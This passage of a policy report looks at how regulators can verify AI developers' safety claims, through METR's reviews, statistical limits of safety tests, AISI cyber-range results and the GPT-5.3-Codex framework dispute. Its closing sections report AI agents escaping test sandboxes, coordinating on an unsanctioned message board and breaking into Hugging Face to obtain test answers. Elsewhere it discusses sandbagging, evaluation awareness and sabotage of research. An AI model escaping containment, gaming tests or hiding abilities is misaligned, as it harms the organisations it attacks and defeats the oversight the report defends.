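| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Published risk report |
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Survey questions, sent privately |
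| The survey's title and headings may have encouraged low answers | Survey questions, sent privately |
| The question assumed "modest" improvements, but the report left out that word | Survey questions, sent privately |
| One person never directly answered | Private correspondence |

A careful reader of the published documents could have found the first four faults, of which the third and fourth are serious. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, but did not explain why AI research would be automated first. Progress could also accelerate sharply if models ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

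But readers of the public text could not tell that the survey was unable to measure a very low risk, or that Anthropic had miscounted the responses. In March, when METR had seen Anthropic's summary and the system card, it criticised the survey as too small to reliably catch dangerous new abilities, but rated the wording of the result as only a minor issue. After seeing the questions and follow-up details, METR rated both the wide range covered by the lowest answer and the missing response as significant.

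Officials could have uncovered all these private facts with one information request: "Send us the survey as staff saw it, every original answer, every later message to respondents about their answers, and every revised answer." The company could replace employees' names with numbers. An official would need to know how surveys go wrong to write this request, but would not need advanced knowledge of AI.

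### Judging the conclusion and the evidence separately

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report. METR's own tests of the model reassured it, as did months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research.

A regulator needs to make these judgments separately, rather than give a single pass or fail, because they require different responses. If a developer has weak evidence for a model that other evidence suggests is safe, the regulator should demand better evidence, but taking the model off the market would be excessive. If the model is dangerous, a carefully argued report does not justify leaving it on the market.

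A regulator judging a company's decision to release a model should also ask what evidence the company had at the time. Months of public use helped METR reach its conclusion in May, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model in February.

Public use also seems to be weaker evidence about sabotage than about automated research. Somebody would probably notice if customers could use Opus 4.6 to automate a whole field of research, but successful sabotage might leave no visible trace. METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident about sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

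A developer may also reuse a poor method on a more capable model. A survey that cannot distinguish 1% from 40% does little harm while the true figure is near zero, but the error becomes dangerous as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had warned after the February survey that such assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous".

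### How the documents changed under review

Anthropic revised its documents in response to METR's criticism. In 2025, an earlier version of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version contained 3 and 9. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so METR had dropped more than 11 of the original 23.

That review ran from 20 August to 28 October. The March review was faster. Anthropic shared its draft on 11 February 2026, METR sent comments on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised draft on 3 March. METR then wrote a second version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dropped two significant and six minor issues but kept both of its main objections.

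For the May review, Anthropic sent its supporting evidence on 6 March. METR supplied a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. One version covered the report as it stood, and the other covered the report with the corrections METR expected. Anthropic was going to disclose the missing survey answer and restore the word "modest". These changes would make the report more accurate but would not strengthen the evidence, which METR still considered inadequate.

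METR published both the original and corrected versions and recommends the original. Someone who saw only the corrected version would not learn that Anthropic had first overstated its result. Regulators should also keep every draft they receive, since an early draft may help show whether a company was careless or acted in good faith.

All three reviews finished after the models were in public use, so a regulator that wants to influence a release would need to work faster or start earlier. METR's comments of 25 February suggest that experienced reviewers can produce a useful first assessment in two weeks if the developer answers questions quickly, but the EU's Code may give officials only about a week.

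### Who controls what the public sees

METR and Anthropic had a mutual confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic checked each review before publication. In 2025 they informally understood that this check was meant to protect secrets, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic requested no changes.

The two reviews in spring 2026 had stricter terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication altogether, though it did not do so. METR reworded one minor issue in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training, and there were no redactions in May. METR could also tell the public that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. But a veto can also make a reviewer more cautious before it writes anything, and readers cannot tell how often that happens.

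METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had different terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning. They also supplied confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies could not veto the public report, but they kept several other protections:

- Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information.
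- Each company could redact or anonymise its own confidential information. METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, for notice and comment but not approval.

METR acknowledged that it needed good relationships with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. One reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation, which seems broadly right, at least while companies can refuse to take part.

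The terms of these reviews continued to change. When three METR reviewers wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic shared only its internal report with them and could still veto publication. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact confidential information from the November assessments, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it.

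These are large improvements in access, but they came from agreements with one company. Anthropic's separate trust can also request an external review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, as the AI writer Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### What a government could compel

The European Commission could demand much of what METR had to negotiate, provided it ties its requests to the AI Act.

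| What METR obtained by agreement | What the Commission could do |
|---|---|
| Answers to its checklist and questions | Make a formal request, with fines for incomplete or misleading replies |
| Summaries of conversations with survey respondents | Demand the original messages and answers |
| Access to internal models | Order access for an evaluation if the legal conditions are met |
| Participation that companies could end without notice | Fine a company that refuses to cooperate |
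| Permission to publish, subject in some cases to a veto | Act on its findings without the company's permission, while protecting business secrets |

The California and New York laws give officials no comparable powers. If governments want private reviewers to do this work instead, as proposals for licensed auditors suggest, they will have to decide which powers to give them.

Legal powers cannot fully replace cooperation. METR's reviewers shared a chat channel with Anthropic's staff and could ask follow-up questions as soon as an answer seemed unclear. A company facing fines might check its answers more carefully, but its lawyers might also make them as narrow as possible. Regulators will therefore need informal technical discussions as well as formal requests.

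Whoever collects this evidence must also protect it. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR paid access to public AI models, according to METR (2026). In May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A government office with unredacted documents from every major developer would be a more attractive target.

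## Independent tests of what a document claims

METR could criticise Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6 and still accept the company's conclusion, partly because METR had tested the model itself. An official who can only read documents has no independent test results to rely on. In the invented example of the 4% hacking score, an information request would reveal the 60% result because the company already had it. If the company had never tested the model with ten attempts and a code editor, no document would contain that result, and someone would have to run the test.

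### Claims that need a test

Company records can settle most claims in a safety framework, such as that the board approved a release. Tests are for claims about how a model or its safeguards behave.

A regulator with limited staff should probably first test the claims that a release decision depends on, especially if the developer's score is close to a threshold. It should also run its own tests where the developer's have become too easy to be informative, as most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had by February 2026. Outsiders can also test a company's internal controls. In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

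### What a government tester needs

Someone who tests the public version of a model measures its abilities and its safeguards together. If the model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have planned one. The tester needs a version without safeguards to measure the model's abilities, and the release version to see how well the safeguards work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that has studied more than 30 frontier systems, has used versions without safeguards to measure hacking ability.

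Testers also need enough computing power to let a model finish. In April 2026, AISI tracked how far models got through a simulated 32-step attack as they used more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), up to 100 million in some runs. On a harder network later in the year, the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would have counted at least half of the model's successes as failures.

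At that price, a dozen runs cost about $2,000, so the larger expense is probably paying the people who design the test. Cybersecurity specialists have to build a network that resembles a real one. Biologists have to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work or only sounds expert. Machine learning engineers give the model suitable tools and look for signs that it is underperforming on purpose.

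A capable model without safeguards is also dangerous to host. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyber tests run by outside organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to make its test realistic, but the security company Irregular had intended its tests to be isolated. A government therefore needs facilities where it controls every connection. It also needs staff with security clearance if the tests draw on classified knowledge.

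Time before release is the hardest of these to supply, since the EU's Code may give officials only about a week. That could be enough to run an existing test, because testers can run many attempts at once, but not to design a new one. After a model first completed AISI's 32-step attack in April, AISI built a series of harder networks. A regulator would likewise have to prepare its tests before it knew which model they were for.

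### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a model report says, "Our filter blocked all 50 of the weapons requests we tried." A regulator repeats the test with 50 requests of its own and also sees no failures. The filter may still fail sometimes, and the regulator wants to know how often.

If the filter's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 independent trials is (1 − p)^50. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

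(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The filter could therefore let through up to about 5.8% of such requests. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Trials, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Fifty trials without a failure are too few to support a claim that a filter blocks 99% of requests. Supporting that claim takes about 300 trials if the filter never fails, or about 470 if it fails once.

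Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. If people make 10,000 such requests a month, about 100 get through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The regulator should also ask how many attempts a user can make before the company closes the account.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. If the testers wrote ten requests and reworded each one four times, they have 50 trials but perhaps little more evidence than ten would give, and the limit could be nearer 26%. If all the requests were in plain English, the result is weak evidence about requests in other languages or in code.

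Weak elicitation is a more serious problem because extra trials do not reduce it. They only make the result more precise for the conditions tested. The filter might stop three hundred clumsy requests and still let a skilled attacker through on the third attempt. In a test of ability, a model could fail a thousand times without tools and still succeed when given them.

Evaluation awareness has a similar effect. Suppose the model recognises 30 of 50 trials as tests and behaves well in those, regardless of how it would behave in real use. Only the other 20 are informative, so the limit rises from 5.8% to about 14%. If it recognises all 50, the trials set no limit. The tester usually won't know which of these situations applies.

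Even a large test can leave doubt about a model's alignment, as OpenAI's safety results for GPT-6 Astra show. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still warns that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. Bengio and colleagues found that models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests. A score can therefore be too high as well as too low.

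Test results for an early version of a model may also not hold for the version the company releases. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six of ten. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed an industrial control simulation that no earlier model had completed, which is better evidence of a real improvement. A regulator that tests an early version should ask what changed afterwards and repeat at least some of the trials on the final version.

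### The details needed to repeat a test

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Oxford argue that the most important claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. They want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to require papers that call a frontier model safe enough to include whatever others need to rerun the evaluation. Their list includes the prompts, code, scoring rules and exact model version. A regulator could ask for the same in a model report, with some additions:

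| Detail | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and changes before release | Whether the result applies to the released model |
| Which safeguards were on | Whether a low score shows inability or refusal |
| The tasks or prompts, and how the testers chose them | Whether they resemble real misuse |
| Instructions, tools and supporting software | How hard the testers tried to bring out the ability |
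| Attempts per task, with limits on time and tokens | Whether the model failed or was cut off |
| Scoring rules, and who or what applied them | What counted as a success |
| Results of every run, including abandoned ones | Whether the company reported only some of them |
| The pass mark and the reason for it | Why the company considers the score safe |
| Faults in the set-up, and signs that the model recognised the test | How far to discount the result |

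A company cannot safely publish all of this, since a good set of weapons questions might help someone build a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that confidential reviewers see material too sensitive to publish. If even the reviewers cannot see it, the document may mention the result but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. That seems a sensible rule for regulators too, because it gives companies a reason to let someone check their results.

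Even after independent testing, outsiders may be unable to verify a developer's safety claims. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI tested the model independently. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key sections and relied largely on internal methods.

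A regulator can repeat a developer's test to check whether the developer reported it accurately, but if the test is badly designed, repeating it will produce the same wrong result. The regulator therefore also needs its own tasks, and should keep some of them secret, because public tasks can end up in a model's training data and the model may then score well from memory.

### The UK's test of two OpenAI models

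On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, an independent test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor (AISI, 2026). OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers can safely stage attacks. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. AISI's earlier ranges lacked many of the defences of a real network and contained planted weaknesses that formed a route for attackers. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI told the models to take control of the research systems, but did not tell them how.

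| Model | Result | Median time per run | Median cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least about 78% under these conditions, by the same calculation as for the filter.

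Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. The range had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders or responding to alerts. Zorz reports that one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and that a network configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. But the models might have been more effective with better tools, a bigger budget or a human partner.

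The result is evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. AISI's test is closer to the second criterion. It is good evidence that the models can do this against one simulated network, but weaker evidence about how many kinds of target they could defeat.

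Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra bears more on the first, because it used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the top category. An official who had seen only the last result might have doubted the Critical rating. The results of the two tests are compatible, because the tests used different tasks and the definition requires only one kind of ability.

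AISI's result is persuasive partly because the models succeeded. Sandbagging or poor tools can hide an ability, but they cannot enable a model to break into a network that is beyond it. The configuration error deserves attention because a faulty set-up can make a task too easy, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the range was still difficult. If a developer had instead claimed that its model was below the threshold, a series of failures on Zero Energy would have supported that claim much less strongly.

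The test also supported a rating OpenAI had already given its own model, and AISI published the results after both models were in use. It therefore shows that a government can check a developer's most serious claim about a model's abilities, but not that it would discover before release that a rating was too low.

### Testing by the US government

The US body that does this work is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which it later renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI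 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The agreements cover tests before release, which can involve models with reduced safeguards. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Some of its work is public, including its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI gave error bars for its results, described its methods in appendices and concluded that the model was well behind the strongest closed American models at hacking.

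The centre has since stopped publishing its reports on models, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre has no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political or industry pressure could alter its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

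It still publishes guidance on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released in draft on 24 November, is about measuring uplift, the extent to which a model improves what a person can do. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI.

A second federal process covers cyber abilities. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests and set a threshold for "covered frontier models", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Participating developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

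That is far more time than the EU's Code guarantees, but participation is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the order for letting the NSA's director set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Some secrecy is reasonable, since detailed cyber tests could help attackers. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had not published even the voluntary framework in September, a month after finalising it. State officials in California or New York who doubt a developer's cyber results therefore have little federal evidence to compare them with.

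## The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex release

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, on 5 February 2026. Within five days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by leaving out a safeguard that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require the safeguard for this model. Testing the model could settle only part of the argument, because the two sides disagreed about what one clause of the framework meant.

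### The clause and the rating

The clause is in a table in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025. For each capability threshold, the table sets out the risk and then the safeguards. The dispute concerns two entries in the row for models at the High level in cybersecurity:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could get round OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its ability to track and reduce all other risks |
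| Safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", as described in Appendix C.2, when the company uses the model internally on a large scale |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Safeguards against misalignment include monitors that stop a model before it does harm and limits on what it can access.

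OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity. But it could not rule this out, so it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards". Most of the safeguards it described were against misuse by customers, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and watching for suspicious accounts.

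OpenAI used a system to review the model's activity inside the company after it had taken place. It acknowledged that this system could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the document in which it justifies its protections. OpenAI therefore did not claim to have met the misalignment standard. It argued in a note in the same part of the system card that the standard did not apply. It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy.

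### Testing each reading against the text

The Midas Project's reading, that the rating alone triggers the safeguards, fits the safeguards column better. The column requires safeguards against misuse "for external deployment" and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. Its drafters could also have limited the misalignment safeguards to autonomous models, but they did not.

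OpenAI's reading relies on the risk column, where the only misalignment risk in the row depends on autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI tells its staff to work out how harm could plausibly occur before choosing safeguards. If a model cannot act alone for long, it is reasonable to ask what harm the extra safeguards would prevent.

But a separate table in the framework already has an entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category, including biology. If OpenAI's reading is right, the requirement in the cybersecurity row adds little to that entry. The biology row has no such requirement, which suggests that OpenAI meant to treat cybersecurity differently. This isn't conclusive, because the separate table lists only "potential" responses, and OpenAI might have meant the cybersecurity row to turn one of them into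 a firm requirement.

Appendix C.2, which the clause cites, is probably the best way to reconcile the two columns. It lists several claims a company could use to meet the misalignment standard, including that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI would support that claim with tests of long-range autonomy. On this reading, a High rating creates the duty, and OpenAI can meet it by showing that the model's autonomy is limited.

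The readings therefore differ mainly in whether OpenAI has to prove that the model's autonomy is limited. It does if limited autonomy is a way of meeting the standard, but if autonomy is part of the trigger, OpenAI doesn't have to do anything until it finds some. In February, OpenAI had no good way to prove this. It wrote that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of tasks on a computer's command line. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it was working on evaluations for this ability.

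### Whether the wording was ambiguous

Several critics rejected OpenAI's description of the clause as ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The AI writer Zvi also found the clause clear and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework (*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*).

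An earlier reading supports OpenAI's claim that its framework was ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, stated that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but called the framework unclear about the role of autonomy. The post is good evidence that the ambiguity was real because it is harshly critical of OpenAI and predates the dispute by ten months. It also shows that a careful reader could find the ambiguity long before OpenAI said it had "recently realized" the problem.

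The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. That seems right. OpenAI published its interpretation on the day of the release, in a note deep in the system card. By then it knew that one reading would put it in breach and the other would not, which gave it a reason to prefer the second. It could instead have amended the framework beforehand and published its reasons, as SB 53 requires. OpenAI would then have had to publicly defend weakening the rule, although the amendment would not have made the model safer.

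Courts often resolve an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Reading safety frameworks the same way would give companies a reason to fix unclear clauses early, while giving companies the benefit of the doubt would encourage them to keep those clauses.

### The evidence about autonomy

OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Some outside evidence supports this. The security company Irregular tested the model on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench, and the model completed none of them. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* lists long-horizon planning among the model's remaining weaknesses.

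Other results in OpenAI's system card suggest the opposite. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testing centre found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. On TerminalBench, the one substitute test OpenAI named, the score rose from 64% to 77.3%, according to Zvi. OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion.

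Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on a model's inability to cause harm, the kind OpenAI was making. However, the tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide its sabotage from real monitoring.

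Zvi objects that OpenAI was cautious about cybersecurity but not about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, but as lacking autonomy even though it had no reliable test for it. The framework does not expressly require the same caution for both, so the objection works better as a criticism of OpenAI's reasoning than as proof that OpenAI breached the framework.

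OpenAI's own definitions make the criticism harder to answer. OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate a whole cyberattack against a reasonably well-defended target. Long-range autonomy means being able to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, so it is difficult to rule out long-range autonomy without also ruling out an automated attack. OpenAI might reply that an automated attack can be short, or that a model can also be rated High because it finds and exploits software flaws, but it would still need to explain which of these applied.

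### Four questions, in order

A regulator should first work out what a clause like this means. An official who starts by asking whether the model was autonomous has already partly accepted that the case depends on autonomy.

1. **What did the clause mean when OpenAI wrote it?** Officials should ask for drafts, comments and guidance to staff from around April 2025. Nobody then knew how GPT-5.3-Codex would score, so these documents are worth more than anyone's later recollection. Staff guidance that stated both conditions would help OpenAI a great deal. A draft from which someone had deleted the autonomy condition would do the opposite.

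2. **Who adopted the narrower reading, and when?** OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so a dated record should exist. Officials should compare that date with the day staff first saw High-level scores. They also need to know when large-scale internal use began, because the clause covers internal use and OpenAI's engineers were using early versions of the model before the release. OpenAI may have owed the safeguards well before 5 February. The framework lets employees report suspected violations, so officials should ask whether anyone did.

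3. **What evidence showed that autonomy was limited?** The request should cover every substitute test, the score, any pass mark and the date OpenAI set it. It should also cover the experts' written judgments, including any disagreement. OpenAI should explain how it weighed Irregular's results against the government centre's.

4. **Did OpenAI change the text afterwards?** It promised in February to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. In August, after its agents had broken out of their test environment, the company was rewriting its safety rules more broadly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Officials should compare the old clause with its replacement. A new condition about autonomy would show what OpenAI wants the rule to be from now on, but would be weak evidence of what it meant in April 2025. They should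 also ask which reading OpenAI applied to later High-rated models in the meantime.

### California's response

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, but told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI transparency and safety. No public finding, penalty or settlement over GPT-5.3-Codex has followed, and California's suit against OpenAI in November 2026 concerns the later break-in at Hugging Face. The office may have investigated and found no breach, may still be investigating, or may never have opened an investigation.

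The break-in revived the argument in July. The OpenAI models involved had reportedly operated on their own for days, and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI could hardly use the same defence for these models, but they were later and more capable, so their conduct does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

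### What watchdogs can find

The Midas Project identified a serious question within days, using only public documents. But the group depended heavily on OpenAI's candour. The company had published its framework, the High rating, the shortcomings of its internal monitoring and its own doubts about the wording. If it had left out the last two, outsiders would have struggled to tell that anything was missing. Zvi points out that enforcing the law here would punish OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest that it hadn't met them. He also thinks the possible fines are too small to delay a release by even a day.

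A regulator could reduce that problem by treating voluntary disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty and by requiring every developer to report how it met each safeguard. Companies would then gain less by staying silent.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, describes similar disputes that the group has found at other companies. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google released an improved version of its Deep Think mode without publishing new risk evaluations, and at first said that the evaluations of an older model covered it.

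In these cases, as in OpenAI's, the company argued that the rule did not apply to the product, and xAI did so even though its rule had a precise number. Officials checking a framework for vagueness should therefore examine which models and uses each commitment covers as closely as they examine the threshold.

These examples do not show how often companies break their frameworks, because a watchdog publishes the failures it finds and nobody has counted the commitments that companies kept. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also does not show that the missing safeguards made anyone less safe. OpenAI may have misread its own rule and still been right that the model could not act alone for long. Someone would need the internal tests and the Safety Advisory Group's records to find out, and the Midas Project had no power to demand them.

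## Investigations after the agent break-ins of 2026

The Midas Project could not make OpenAI hand over its records on GPT-5.3-Codex. Three government bodies have used legal powers to demand such records since AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. They are California's attorney general, the EU's AI Office and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. California has sued OpenAI, but by 6 December no court or regulator had announced a finding against either company over the break-ins.

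### The break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that it had tried to cut off from the internet. Agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and believes that they were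 after the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had a written agreement with OpenAI when the attack happened. Bonta was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, and the agreement included binding security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. This account comes from Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. A breach might be easier to prove than deception, because the state would not have to show that anyone was likely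 to be misled.

California Attorney General Bonta had opened an investigation by early September. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. SB 53 does not create a subpoena power, so the office had to use its general powers. Its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and broader monitoring of whether AI companies obey California law.

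California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI gave the state public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

According to the state, OpenAI told the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

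How bad that number is depends on what OpenAI counted as an incident. An agent that sent one forbidden request to a website and a group of agents that spent two days hacking a company might each count as one. To tell them apart, an official would need a list showing, for each incident, the date, the model version, the systems the agents reached, who noticed and how long it took them to notice.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the cases in the state's complaint. They include earlier incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation and the software repository RubyGems, and the taking of data from Australian government websites. In another case, agents gained administrator control of important OpenAI systems, including its store of passwords and keys. OpenAI has told dozens more organisations that agents got into their computers. California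 says some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena. A state can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but a lawsuit also allows discovery, in which each side must give relevant documents to the other and answer questions under oath. The state may therefore be able to use the lawsuit to obtain what it says OpenAI withheld from the investigation.

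### OpenAI's assurances and the state's allegations

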